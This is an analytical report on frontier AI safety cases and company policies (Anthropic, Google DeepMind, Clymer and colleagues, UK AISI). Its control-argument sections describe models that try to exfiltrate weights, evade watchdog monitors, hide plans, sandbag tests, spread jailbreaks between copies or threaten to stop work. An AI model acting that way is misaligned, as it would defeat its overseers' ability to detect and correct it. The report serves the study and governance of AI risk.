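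The same two executives decide whether the safeguards are good enough, and they inform the board and the Trust before going ahead. Anthropic then has to review and re-approve the safeguards at least once a year.

If the safeguards aren't ready, the executives can approve interim measures that give the same level of assurance but are quicker to put in place. Anthropic could, for instance, block certain answers or send questions in one field to a weaker model. If no interim measure is adequate, Anthropic must withdraw the model and replace it with one below the threshold. If the problem is security, it must delete the weights. Until it meets the ASL-3 security standard, it can't train another model of equal or greater ability. Anthropic thought it would rarely need these stronger restrictions because interim measures were available.

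### How much the executives can decide

Within days of the revision, SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, argued that Anthropic had replaced precise thresholds and safeguards with vaguer descriptions. It said outsiders now had to trust the company to act appropriately and could verify few of its commitments.

In an online discussion of the new policy, one critic went further, writing that the trigger for stronger safeguards now depended on the personal judgement of Amodei and Kaplan instead of tests, and that a chief executive has a huge incentive to release models. Another commenter disagreed, saying that the 2023 policy hadn't fully specified its tests either, and that under the new one the executives could act only on a case their staff had already made. On this reading, the new policy let Amodei reject that case but not declare a model safe on his own. The critic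 accepted both corrections but still thought a rule based on passing half of a set of tasks was more objective than a judgement reached inside the company.

The texts support parts of both positions. Anthropic had called the five autonomy tasks of 2023 placeholders, and it hadn't published any pass mark for biological weapons. But the old policy restricted the executives in one way that neither commenter mentioned. If a model set off a warning test and Anthropic concluded that the test was too cautious, Anthropic had to write new tests and amend the policy before resuming training. An amendment needed the board's approval, after consultation with the Trust. Under the 2024 procedure, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can resolve such a case themselves and then notify the board.

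Anthropic explains in the change log that it made this change because its most accurate tests change too often for the board to approve each one in advance. It also argues that fixed tests can miss new risks, or trigger well before a model is dangerous. Both points are fair, and the 2023 autonomy test illustrates the second. However, a board could approve the standard of evidence without approving each test, or vote on the finished Capability Report.

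The idea that executives can only veto a case also depends on staff being willing to tell the executives they work for that no good case exists. Anthropic set up an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of the policy, with a route to the board for complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer, and promised to protect people who use it. It also promised a roughly annual outside review of whether it had followed its own procedures. These measures would help more with a skipped step than with a weak argument that two executives had accepted, because accepting a weak argument needn't break any rule and the outside reviewers don't assess whether the conclusions were right.

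Anthropic also loosened its safety margins. In 2023 it tested models after every fourfold increase in effective compute and aimed for its tests to trigger at about one-sixth of the dangerous level. A model just below the trigger at one check could therefore be at most two-thirds of the way to the dangerous level at the next. The 2024 policy keeps the fourfold interval but replaces the sixfold buffer with informal forecasts. Anthropic says the science of evaluation isn't mature enough to support a precise figure. That is a good reason to doubt the sixfold figure, but it supports a larger buffer as much as it supports having no fixed buffer.

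Anthropic also drew on a review of its own compliance during its first year under the policy. It found that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late, and that the rules for recording changes to the placeholder tests were unclear. Standard techniques might also have got slightly better performance out of the model in some tests. Anthropic judged that these problems had posed little risk to safety, and concluded that it needed more flexibility and better tracking of compliance.

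The missed deadline supports a longer testing interval. Anthropic doubled the interval for accumulated improvements from three months to six, explaining that the shorter one had led its teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones. The underpowered tests, however, suggest that Anthropic needed stricter rules about how hard its testers must try to draw out a model's capabilities. The revision instead replaced a specific rule, that testers should spend 1% of a model's training compute on the attempt, with a promise to match the efforts of a realistic attacker. The new standard could be more demanding than the old rule, but an outsider would find it harder to check.

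Critics also objected to a change in the autonomy threshold. Under the 2023 policy, early signs that a model could replicate itself would have triggered ASL-3. In 2024 Anthropic turned this threshold into a checkpoint, which leads to further testing and preparation but doesn't automatically require stronger safeguards. Anthropic said it had set the original threshold while still working out what the threats were, and no longer thought that abilities at that level needed ASL-3.

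A footnote also says that Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent protections, because Anthropic's models would then add little to the total risk. Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall danger and put significant effort into persuading the US government to act. The board would also have to approve the change, as with any amendment. In 2023, Anthropic took nearly the opposite position, writing that catastrophic risk from other companies' models didn't make such risk from its own models acceptable. It foresaw loosening the rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards an imminent global catastrophe.

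### The case about misaligned goals

The third argument concerns the AI research and development threshold. A model that could do the work of a junior researcher might speed up AI development beyond anyone's ability to assess the results. If it had goals of its own, it would also be well placed to interfere with the company's research, including safety research.

To quantify "dramatic acceleration", Anthropic estimated how fast effective compute had grown between 2018 and 2024. It multiplied growth in computing power (4.2 times a year) by gains from better algorithms (2.8 times) and from improvements after training (3 times), which gives about 35 times a year. A model would reach the threshold if it led to two years of that progress in one, an increase of 35², or roughly 1,200 times, which Anthropic rounds to 1,000.

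At that point Anthropic expected to need at least ASL-3 security, and probably more, along with "a strong affirmative case" about the risk of models pursuing misaligned goals. The case would have to be made "with accountability for both the reasoning and implementation", a phrase the policy doesn't explain. In a footnote, Anthropic promised more precise requirements once models reached an earlier checkpoint, the ability to do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take a human expert two to eight hours.

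The checkpoint also made the ordinary assessment easier. If the hypothetical successor model can't do tasks of that length on its own, Anthropic may conclude that it is below the research threshold without testing for full automation. Once a model can do them, the company has to test for the research threshold itself and work out what the misalignment case must contain. Anthropic therefore committed in October 2024 to writing a requirement later, when it might already have the model that the requirement covered.

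It was not yet clear how to write such a case. In November 2024, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* published "Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components", by the researcher Roger Grosse. It presents three hypothetical arguments that a developer might use to rule out misalignment risks in a model capable of sabotage. Grosse wrote that the sketches weren't an official plan and that he wasn't speaking for the company. He acknowledged that none of them fully addressed the risk of sabotage. One relied on interpretability, the approach Amodei had described at the summit a year earlier.

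By May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had split the research threshold in two. A model reaches the lower one, AI R&D-4, when it can fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and the higher one, AI R&D-5, when it can dramatically accelerate progress. At AI R&D-4, Anthropic "will develop" an affirmative case, whereas in 2024 it only expected to need one. In the case, Anthropic must identify "the most immediate and relevant risks" from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it has reduced them to acceptable levels. As relevant, it will describe evidence about the model's abilities and alignment, protections such as monitoring, and its overall reasoning. For AI R&D-5, Anthropic again said only that it expected to require a case.

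The 2025 version is firmer than the one before it, but its requirement differs from the 2023 sketch and is probably easier to meet. The 2023 case had to show that a model wouldn't try to undermine the company's safety measures. Under the 2025 wording, a model might still be inclined to try, as long as monitoring and other safeguards keep the risk acceptable. This case is more feasible because a developer can test whether its monitoring catches bad behaviour without fully understanding the model's internals. However, it also depends on those safeguards continuing to work as models improve. Interpretability is no longer a named requirement, though it could supply some of the evidence on alignment.

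Anthropic still didn't say how low an acceptable risk would be. Its criteria for a Safeguards Report covered misuse and theft, but it had no equivalent list for misalignment, so whoever judged the first real case would have to decide what counted as enough. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was a practice attempt at such a case in October 2025, before Anthropic considered that any of its models had reached the threshold. The policy wording it addressed lasted only until February 2026, when Anthropic (2026) released a rewritten policy.

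## Proposals that left the judge open: Clymer and co-authors, Google DeepMind and the UK institute

In Anthropic's policy, and in Buhl and colleagues' account of self-regulation, a company's own leaders judge the safety case. Other proposals from 2024 left open who would judge it. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) published the fullest of these, *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, in March, seven months before Buhl and colleagues' paper. According to Feakins and colleagues, two major international documents, the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus on research priorities, draw on both papers to define a safety case.

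Clymer and colleagues want the developer to write the case and an "evaluator" to assess it, which could be a regulator, an industry committee or some other body. They advise companies as well as regulators, and they cover internal deployment (use of a model inside the company that built it) as well as public release. But much of the detail assumes a judge with authority over the developer. If the developer wants to keep a system running past the agreed date, a regulator has to reassess it. If new evidence undermines the case, auditors can revoke the approval. An internal safety team could do the same work, but the company's chief executive could overrule it.

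### One deployment decision in six steps

Clymer and colleagues base their procedure on failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers examine how each part of a system could fail and what would follow. Their example decision is whether to give 1,000 beta testers access to an AI system through a chat window.

The developer first describes what it wants to deploy and where. The description covers the model, the software around it, any second model that screens its answers, the contractors who review flagged conversations, and the procedures for restricting or ending the test. Clymer and colleagues call this collection a macrosystem. The evaluator may need sensitive details, such as how the developer trained the model.

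Next, the developer replaces the vague claim that the system "won't cause a catastrophe" with a list of specific outcomes that must not happen. For the beta test, the list might include the model copying its own weights off the company's servers and a tester using the model to build a biological weapon. In the rest of the case, the developer argues that none of these outcomes will occur, so the case does not cover dangers missing from the list.

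Third, the developer justifies its assumptions about things other than the AI's behavior. For example, the weights will stay on the servers only if outside hackers can't steal them, which depends on the hackers' skill and the company's security. The developer might justify this assumption by hiring auditors to try to break in.

The developer then divides the macrosystem into parts small enough to analyse. In the beta test, one part could be a single copy of the chat model and the "watchdog" model that monitors it. If a thousand testers were chatting at once, there would be a thousand such pairs.

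The fifth step is to estimate the risk that any one pair causes a listed outcome on its own. If each of *n* pairs had an independent probability *p* of doing so, the total risk would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 1,000 pairs and a probability of one in a million each, the total is about 0.1%. Clymer and colleagues reject this calculation, partly because it leaves out what the developer would do after a failed attempt. A developer that caught one copy of the model trying to steal its own weights would examine the other 999 much more closely.

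They consider an extreme policy under which the developer shuts everything down after the first clear attempt and restarts only when the evaluator has approved the safety case again. A catastrophe then requires an attempt to succeed before the developer catches one. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, is caught with probability *c*, and otherwise fails unnoticed, leaving the AI free to try again. If attempts are independent, the chance of a success before a capture is:

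*s* / (*s* + *c*)

As an invented example, if 1% of attempts succeed (*s*) and the watchdog catches 50% (*c*), the chance is about 2%. If there is also a 10% chance that any copy makes a competent attempt during the beta test, the overall risk is about 0.2%. Improving the watchdog until it catches 99% of attempts would halve the overall risk to 0.1%. The developer could estimate *s* and *c* by building a mock version of the company's systems and having the model pursue the best strategies its testers can find. It would then count how often the model succeeds and how often the watchdog catches it.

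But real attempts wouldn't be independent, because an AI that failed unnoticed might learn how the monitoring works. Clymer and colleagues suggest allowing for this by giving the model some practice attempts before measuring its success rate.

Finally, the developer considers what many copies could do together. They might all attack at once, in which case shutting them down after catching the first would be too late. They might pool their knowledge to do something no single copy could. If hospitals or power grids depended on them, they could threaten to stop work. That threat hardly applies to a chat test with 1,000 people, but a jailbreak that spreads between copies could matter if they can exchange messages. To measure the effect of pooling, the developer could compare the quality of work produced by 10, 100 and 1,000 copies. Clymer and colleagues warn that the models might deliberately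 underperform in such a test, and suggest checking a random sample of their output.

The developer sets this out in a diagram that links each claim to the claims and evidence beneath it. The developer can also assign a probability to each claim and combine the probabilities into an overall estimate, as engineers have done for some NASA spacecraft. The evaluator uses the completed case to decide whether the beta test may go ahead.

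### Four kinds of argument

In the fifth step, the developer has to explain why each part of the system is safe. Clymer and colleagues sort the possible reasons into four categories, which they illustrate by asking why a robber won't steal a diamond.

An inability argument is that a system lacks the abilities it would need to cause serious harm, as an infant lacks the abilities needed to commit a robbery. The argument has to hold even if anyone could download the model and run it without restrictions. Clymer and colleagues considered it practical and potentially strong in 2024, but expected it to fail as models improved, since a system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have at least one of the dangerous abilities, such as earning enough money online to pay for copies of itself. Buhl and colleagues and Goemans and colleagues later worked out this kind of argument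 in more detail.

In a control argument, the developer claims that the model might be able to cause a catastrophe if it were free to act, but that monitoring, isolation or other restrictions prevent it. The developer assumes that the model and some of its users are trying as hard as they can to get round the restrictions, and shows that they would fail. The argument depends on keeping the weights secure, because a thief could run the model without any restrictions. It also depends on testers who are at least as good as the model at finding ways round the restrictions, which would be hard to show if the model were better than people at planning.

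In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the model could cause a catastrophe but reliably behaves as intended. Good behaviour in tests isn't enough to show this, since a rare input might trigger a failure that no test revealed, or the model might behave well only until it had a real opportunity to do harm. Clymer and colleagues borrow a partial remedy from car design, where independent brakes on each wheel keep one snapped cable from causing a crash. Having several AI systems monitor one another offers similar protection, unless they all fail together. Ruling out the possibility that a model is waiting for an opportunity to do harm would probably take fundamental advances in research.

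In a deference argument, an AI adviser whose judgement is at least as good as that of human experts tells the evaluator that another AI system is safe. The developer must first make a trustworthiness argument for the adviser, showing that it is competent and honest. No AI system was credible enough for this role in 2024, but Clymer and colleagues thought deference arguments might become necessary once AI systems and their surroundings were too complex for people to assess. The human evaluator would still make the formal decision, but would rely on an AI for much of the judgement behind it.

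Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move through the categories in this order as models became more powerful. They rated 16 example arguments on how soon a developer could use them, how much confidence they could provide and how powerful a system they could cover. None got the top rating on all three. In an online discussion of the paper, one commenter objected that almost none of the arguments rated "strong" could make the risk acceptable on its own. Clymer replied that the ratings were upper limits, and gave the example of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019 that obviously wasn't going to cause a catastrophe. An evaluator therefore has to judge how well an argument works for a particular system, and can't approve the system just because that type of argument is highly rated.

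### A limit of 0.1% per deployment window

Clymer and colleagues consider a system safe enough if the estimated probability that it causes a catastrophe during its "deployment window" is below an acceptable limit, such as 0.1%. The window is the period for which the developer has approval to run the system in a given setting. At the end of a beta test with a three-month window, for example, the developer would have to stop or go back to the evaluator, much as firms in other industries have to renew safety certificates.

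The 0.1% (10⁻³) limit has no fixed time period, so it cannot be compared directly with the limit of 10⁻⁷ per year in Buhl and colleagues' illustrative case, though the number is 10,000 times larger. A developer that ran four consecutive three-month windows, each with a 0.1% risk, would face a total risk of about 0.4% over the year. With twelve one-month windows, the total would be about 1.2%. An evaluator that fixed the limit but not the length of the window would therefore let a developer take more risk each year by applying more often.

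The two limits also cover different harms. Buhl and colleagues' figure is for an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Clymer and colleagues let the user specify the severity, suggesting billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. A cyberattack that cost $5 billion and killed nobody could count as a catastrophe under their definition but not under Buhl and colleagues'. Converting one limit into the other would require knowing the length of the window, agreeing on a definition of the harm, and estimating how much more often the milder events happen.

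Clymer and colleagues recommend lower limits for worse outcomes and did not mean 0.1% to apply to every kind of catastrophe. They point to aviation, where a standard table sets out which combinations of likelihood and severity are unacceptable. They want a much lower limit for the permanent loss of human control over the future than for ten deaths, and the harms from AI might range from one to the other.

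### Putting the system on trial

A well-argued safety case can still omit the most important danger, and its reader may not notice. Clymer and colleagues take this criticism from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. They also cite Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the Nimrod inquiry and proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases" so that reviewers would focus on what could go wrong.

Clymer and colleagues would keep the safety case and add a risk case, in which a separate party argues that the system is unsafe. The evaluator would read both before deciding, a process they compare to putting the AI system "on trial". In the beta test, the developer might have listed theft of the weights and help with weapons as its unacceptable outcomes. The experts writing the risk case might point out that the copies could pass a jailbreak to one another, or that the watchdog was trained on the same data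 as the model it watched and so might make the same mistakes. The developer would reply, and this could go on for several rounds, ideally with some discussion in person.

They model these discussions on the US Food and Drug Administration's advisory committees, where outside experts discuss products such as new medicines. They like that the public can often take part, that discussions go on the public record unless they involve commercial secrets, and that the committee holds a formal vote.

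This goes further than the internal stress-testing that Buhl and colleagues recommend, because the critics have to make a complete argument of their own and don't work for the developer. It would also cost more. Clymer and colleagues want the risk case to get at least as much expert effort as the safety case, and suggest that regulators fund capable red teams to achieve this. An industry committee would need other funding, probably from the companies whose systems it was judging. A single company could commission a risk case about its own model, but it would choose the critics and decide how much they could see.

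Clymer and colleagues want outside auditors to keep checking after approval that the safety case still holds, because users may find new jailbreaks and a model that continues to learn may acquire dangerous knowledge. If the case no longer holds, they want the developer to lose its approval immediately.

They also want evaluators to publish guidelines on what counts as enough evidence, as Britain's nuclear regulator does. Where possible, evaluators should then turn accepted arguments into "hard standards", fixed requirements that leave little room for judgement. Their example is Anthropic's 2023 promise to secure a model's weights in specific ways if the model could survive and replicate on the internet. The promise rests on the argument that a model is probably safe if it can't replicate, or if the company has secured its weights and adequately monitors what it does on the company's servers.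 An outsider could check compliance with the rule without repeating the whole argument.

Buhl and colleagues saw an advantage in moving the other way, using safety cases to replace detailed rules in frameworks with broad standards. A company might use both approaches in turn, arguing from first principles about a new kind of danger and then adopting a fixed rule once experts agreed on the answer. But models change quickly, and a rule can remain in force after the argument for it has failed. Clymer and colleagues therefore want each standard to include the argument behind it. If researchers found that models could hide their plans from a monitor, for example, an evaluator could see at once which standards relied on monitoring.

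### Google DeepMind's safety case with red team validation

Two months later, Google DeepMind used the term "safety case" in its own policy, the *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024). The framework defined seven dangerous levels of ability in autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. One was the ability to help an amateur carry out sophisticated attacks, such as disrupting critical national infrastructure. The company aimed to test its models for warning signs after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

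The framework also had four levels of protection for deployed models, numbered 0 to 3. At level 2, "Safety case with red team validation", Google DeepMind would use a safety case to set a target for how robust its safeguards had to be, given the dangerous ability and how it planned to release the model. A red team would then test the safeguards, and the company would deploy the model only after showing that they met the target. For example, if the safety case showed that the risk was acceptable as long as attackers got seriously harmful help no more than twice a year, the red team's results would have to support the claim that the safeguards could keep incidents that rare.

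Google DeepMind used the safety case to choose the pass mark, and later tests determined whether the model had passed. The safety case therefore came earlier than it did for Buhl and colleagues, who wanted leadership to read a finished argument that included the test results. If the pass mark was too lenient, a dangerous model could get through even if the red team did its job perfectly.

Google DeepMind didn't say who would write the safety case, who would approve the target, or whether the red team would come from outside the company. It also hadn't decided which dangerous abilities would require Level 2. It called the levels illustrative and promised to match them to abilities later, so the first version of the framework didn't require a safety case for any particular model.

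If a model triggered a warning before suitable protections were ready, the company would pause further deployment or development, or add measures such as more precise tests. The second option meant that a missing safeguard wouldn't automatically stop a release. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) wrote in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* that the company should consider the overall balance of benefits and risks when responding to a warning. The person approving a release would then have to consider more than whether the safety case was sound.

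Google DeepMind was still exploring how to involve independent third parties and when to alert "relevant stakeholder bodies". OpenAI made a firmer commitment in its framework. Excerpts collected by METR show that it promised to have independent auditors check its evaluations, although it didn't call for a safety case.

Stein-Perlman (2024), in *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious*, complained that the framework often used the word "aim" but never "commit", and that it was unclear whether "deployment" included use inside the company. A senior Google DeepMind staff member replied that "deployment" normally meant external deployment, though Level 2 included some protection against internal misuse. He said the company preferred to try the framework out before making firmer promises because the science was at an early stage. The early state of the science explains the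 lack of fixed thresholds better than the lack of a named approver, since a company can name one without any scientific progress.

Nine months later, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) partly settled who would judge the safety case, which the 2024 framework had left open. A model that had reached a dangerous level of ability for misuse could go on general release only after "the appropriate corporate governance body" had found the safety case adequate. The judge would therefore come from inside the company, as at Anthropic. Google DeepMind named three internal councils that might approve its response to a warning, including its AGI Safety Council, but didn't say which would judge the safety case. Version 2.0 also changed the safety case into an assessment of finished safeguards, as in Buhl and colleagues' proposal.

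In April 2026, Google DeepMind still relied on an internal judge but had changed what that judge would decide. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), an "appropriate governance function" decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, based on a risk assessment that the safety case supplements. The requirement now also covers high-risk internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

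### The UK institute and everyday uses

The UK AI Safety Institute did not propose itself as the evaluator, although it was a government body with the expertise to test frontier models. In its 2024 statement, it expected developers to build safety cases suited to their own systems and offered to act as a hub for research on how to do so. Its staff would write sketches of possible arguments, bring researchers together, and informally look for weaknesses in other people's sketches. It had already begun collaborating with two frontier AI companies and several research groups.

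The institute didn't assign anyone to review a real case or decide on a release. It focused on the earlier problem that nobody could yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2024. Researchers disagreed about whether such models would try to subvert safety measures and which methods would work if they did. Anyone sketching a case would have to guess the results of future experiments. The institute still wanted the guesses to be detailed, because critics can find flaws in a specific argument more easily than in a general one.

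In 2025 the institute said more about how developers might use a finished safety case. Hilton, Buhl and colleagues (2025) argued in *Safety Cases: A scalable approach to Frontier AI safety* that safety cases could help demonstrate safety to decision-makers and help companies keep the promises they had made at Seoul. An accompanying post by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, described a simple process. A writer sends the case to a red team, which either returns it with criticisms or passes it to a decision-maker, who can also send it back. The red team could be a third party. Buhl and colleagues thought that, for the time being, safety cases were probably "most useful for internal company decision-making".

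Their examples include decisions much smaller than a release, such as whether to train a model to refuse questions about stealing money from a bank. If the developer keeps a safety case up to date while it builds the model, its engineers can check whether the argument for safety depends on such refusals. If it does, they have a reason to do the training, but they may decide to spend their time elsewhere if other safeguards already cover the danger.

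An incident response team could use the safety case after release. If somebody posts a new jailbreak on social media, the team could check whether the case from the launch allowed for this. If the case assumed that some jailbreaks would get through and that account monitoring would catch the people using them, the existing safeguards may be enough. If it assumed that the model would refuse, the jailbreak has undermined part of the argument and the team needs to improve the safeguards.

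Both teams can benefit from a safety case without an independent judge, as long as it is accurate, current and clear about which safeguards the conclusion depends on. A case written mainly to win approval might serve them badly, since its writers would have reason to play down the weak points that an incident team most needs to find. These uses also require less confidence than a release decision, so an imperfect case can still help engineers set priorities. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to write a full and correct case. The open problems they listed included how to state the main claim and how to measure confidence in the arguments for it.

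### Who writes, reviews and decides in the 2024 proposals

The table compares the arrangements as they stood in 2024. Goemans and colleagues' cyber template, published that November, is a model argument that a developer could use under any of them.

| Proposal | Who writes the case | Who reviews it | Who decides | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clymer and colleagues, March | Developer | Evaluator, such as a regulator or industry committee, which also reads a third party's risk case | The evaluator | No approval to deploy, or loss of an existing approval |
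| Google DeepMind, May | Not stated | Not stated, though a red team tests the safeguards | Not stated | At Level 2, no deployment until the safeguards meet the target |
| UK AISI, 2024 | Developer | Not stated, though the institute informally reviews sketches | Not stated | Not stated |
| Buhl and colleagues, October (self-regulation) | A designated team at the developer | An internal review team, with outside help where possible | Senior leadership | No deployment, if the company has made the recommended commitment |
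| Anthropic, October (Capability and Safeguards Reports) | Anthropic's staff | Internal teams and outside experts give feedback | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Anthropic treats the model as past the threshold, or restricts it until the safeguards are adequate |

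## Why proposers began inside the company and what they expected to change

The proposers began with internal use mainly because developers could start at once. Developers had the models, the test results and, in several cases, a safety framework, while no government had a body ready to read a complete safety case and rule on it. The proposers expected that having to write down its argument would make it harder for a company to release a model based on a few reassuring scores. They stated some of their reasons, but others have to be inferred from their advice. Several of the reasons explain why the developer should write the case but not who should judge it.

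### Reasons for starting inside

Buhl and colleagues wrote that before a government could use safety cases, it would have to appoint or create a review body, give it secure storage for commercially sensitive documents, and perhaps pay unusually high public-sector salaries to attract people who understand frontier models. It would also need checks on the reviewers, such as an appeals process or regular audits. A company could begin with staff it already had. Buhl and colleagues advised developers not to wait for better methods, but accepted that regulators might want to wait until they could explain what they expected. Under this advice companies would go first, though Buhl and colleagues didn't say this was because no regulator was ready. That reason is an inference.

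Some outsiders already saw parts of the evidence. In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic promised to notify a US government body if a model needed more than ASL-2 protection. It also planned to share its confidential list of worrying weapons-related abilities with AI safety institutes. But nobody outside the company had the job of reading the whole argument and deciding whether it was good enough.

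The proposers were most open about the need for practice, which Buhl and colleagues considered essential to improving the methods. UK AISI thought it crucial to start well before anyone could write a full safety case. It acknowledged that AI might stop improving before it became dangerous enough to need safety cases, but argued that researchers should prepare for both possibilities because nobody knew which would happen.

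Clymer and colleagues had noticed the same gap in proposed legislation. A California bill introduced in 2024 would have required developers to make a "positive safety determination", and Clymer and colleagues complained that such requirements were too vague about the evidence. A regulator enforcing such a rule that year would have had almost no examples to help decide what counted as an adequate determination.

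Gaining practice is a good reason to write safety cases early, but a weaker reason to let the company judge them alone. UK AISI was already looking for flaws in safety case sketches, and a developer could have sent it a real case. An unstated reason for keeping the first attempts inside the company may be that if a regulator approved a badly argued case, the developer could cite an official approval that meant very little but carried more authority than a mistaken internal memo.

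Buhl and colleagues also argued that developers know more than governments do, because expertise in frontier AI is concentrated in the companies and they learn about a new model first. Some of what their staff know would be hard to pass on even if the law required it. They gave this as a reason to make developers responsible for working out adequate safety practices, including under regulation. Nuclear operators have a similar advantage, but the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation still assesses their safety cases.

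Anthropic cited uncertainty about future safeguards as a reason for revising its policy repeatedly. In better-understood fields, regulators can set numerical standards. Clymer and colleagues cite an aviation standard that requires a navigation system to estimate an aircraft's position to within 10 nautical miles, with a specified reliability. AI developers had no equally settled figure for resistance to jailbreaks, and Anthropic had found that its own detailed testing rules could go out of date as research advanced. Such uncertainty favours a safety argument over a fixed list of safeguards, but a regulator could also ask for such an argument.

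Existing safety frameworks made internal use easier. A framework identifies which models need a decision and sometimes who will make it, so a company with a framework already had a place for safety cases in its procedures. Developers had published more than 11 frameworks by February 2025, when Buhl, Hilton and colleagues judged safety cases most useful for internal decisions. They presented safety cases as a way to carry out the plans in those frameworks but didn't explain that judgment, so its link to the frameworks is an inference.

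Anthropic was the most explicit about where internal practice might lead. It wanted its approach to be "exportable" and called the policy a proof of concept that other companies could adopt. It hoped the policy would eventually offer useful lessons for regulation. Buhl and colleagues, like Clymer and colleagues, thought regulators could turn good practice from safety cases into precise rules for later models of similar ability. For example, if several leading developers had shown that a certain kind of monitoring worked, a smaller company that reached the same level two years later could simply install it.

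A company that judges its own safety cases also keeps control of its release dates. Anthropic didn't give this as a reason, but it would appeal to any developer.

### The changes they expected

The proposers expected at least five changes. The right-hand column lists evidence that would count against each one. This evidence is inferred and doesn't come from the proposals.

| Expected change | What would count against it |
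|---|---|
| The people who want to release a model have to show that it is safe | The company releases a model after inconclusive tests without adding safeguards |
| Hidden assumptions become visible | A model causes harm because of an assumption that nobody wrote down |
| Executives understand what the test results mean | Executives approve a release because of good scores, but can't say which claim the scores support |
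| New evidence after release shows which claim has failed | The company fixes a problem without checking whether its argument still holds |
| Researchers look for the missing evidence | The same gap appears in one safety case after another |

An invented example shows how these changes are supposed to happen. A company wants to release a model but worries that it could help a novice make a biological weapon. The company gives 20 volunteers a version without safeguards and two weeks to complete a harmless task that stands in for the real one. None succeeds. In a separate test, the version intended for release refuses 98% of harmful requests.

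If the company makes an inability argument, which has to hold without any safeguards, the refusal rate is irrelevant and the conclusion depends entirely on the volunteers. If novices had a 14% chance of success, there would be about a 5% chance that all 20 would fail (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the study can't confidently rule out a success rate that high. To lower this upper bound on the success rate from 14% to 1%, the company would need about 300 volunteers, all of whom failed.

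Reviewers who needed proof of danger to stop the release would have none. With a safety case, they would instead ask whether the company could accept a risk that high, and send the case back if it couldn't. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes this as a shift from identifying failures afterwards to proving safety beforehand.

The argument also depends on assumptions that neither test checks. The stand-in task has to be at least as easy as the real one, or failing it would prove little. Two weeks has to be long enough, although the attacker in Anthropic's policy has up to a year. Buhl and colleagues thought that writing out such assumptions would be especially useful in AI, where risk assessment is new and people are likely to make mistakes. It also helps people find exactly where they disagree. A biologist might accept the number of volunteers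 but think the task was far too hard.

Senior executives usually haven't run the tests and may not know what they measure, so Buhl and colleagues thought that explaining to them why each result matters could be critical. In the example, the chief executive would learn that the argument depends on the failure of 20 people and that the impressive refusal rate has no bearing on it. Anthropic expected its Capability and Safeguards Reports to give decision-makers a more complete picture of the risk by bringing all the evidence together, and hoped the reports would also make it easier to get useful feedback.

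After the release, somebody finds a jailbreak that gets round the refusals. The inability argument still holds, because it never relied on them. Then somebody publishes a prompting technique that lets novices complete the stand-in task. The central claim is now false, so the company has to make a different argument, perhaps based on its safeguards, or withdraw the model. Without a written case, the jailbreak might cause more alarm than the prompting technique, even though it matters less to the argument.

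The example also shows the company that it needs to study more volunteers, run a longer trial and use a task that experts agree is no harder than the real one. UK AISI expected sketches of safety cases to show the whole field which evidence each safety method would need and where researchers should put more effort.

All of this assumes that the company looks for weaknesses in its argument as hard as it looks for support. Buhl and colleagues warned that, without capable reviewers, errors and confirmation bias can badly distort safety cases.

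### The expected costs

Buhl and colleagues expected safety cases to require two kinds of work from companies. A safety case presupposes fairly good risk management, so a company that managed risk badly would have to improve before it could write a sound one. They thought this should take little extra effort for companies that were already keeping their Seoul commitments. Every company would also have to keep records and organise them into an argument, although templates and shared industry guidance could reduce the work.

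The safeguards that support a safety case may cost far more than writing it. Anthropic expected its ASL-3 security standard to require roughly 5–10% of its employees to work on security or closely related tasks. A developer with a dangerous model would need many of those people even without a safety case, so only part of the expense is due to using safety cases.

The paperwork could still deter companies. Nuclear safety cases can run to hundreds of pages. Joshua Clymer, lead author of the March 2024 proposal, later said that AI companies could already build comprehensive safety cases, but that publishing them was more work than it was worth. He thought the term "safety case" might be a handicap in the United States, because people associated it with slow, burdensome regulation.

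Neither kind of cost includes a delayed release, which could be the most expensive consequence. If a safety case fails its review a week before launch, the company has to hold back a finished product while its competitors sell theirs.

### The objection that voluntary use delays scrutiny

Commercial pressure is the strongest reason to doubt a voluntary safety case. A company can easily keep its commitment as long as its cases support the releases it wants. When a case would block a valuable product, the company can lower the standard, rewrite the argument or drop the requirement without outside approval.

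Under Anthropic's 2024 policy, the two executives who judge the reports also propose changes to the policy, subject to the board's approval. Anthropic promised to publish each new version before it took effect, so outsiders would see a change but couldn't prevent it.

In May 2024, Anthropic wrote that deciding in advance which test results would be intolerable helped protect its standards from production pressures, even if the resulting thresholds were somewhat crude. Five months later it dropped its preset tests, and with them some of that protection.

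*Taking control* (2023), published soon after Anthropic's first policy, argues that policies based on tests for dangerous abilities reverse the proper burden of proof, because they let companies keep building more powerful models until the danger has already appeared. It calls for a ban on AI development above a certain level of computing power unless the developer provides affirmative evidence of safety. Anthropic's 2024 revision partly answers the objection about burden of proof by counting an inconclusive result against the model, but Anthropic still decides whether a result is inconclusive.

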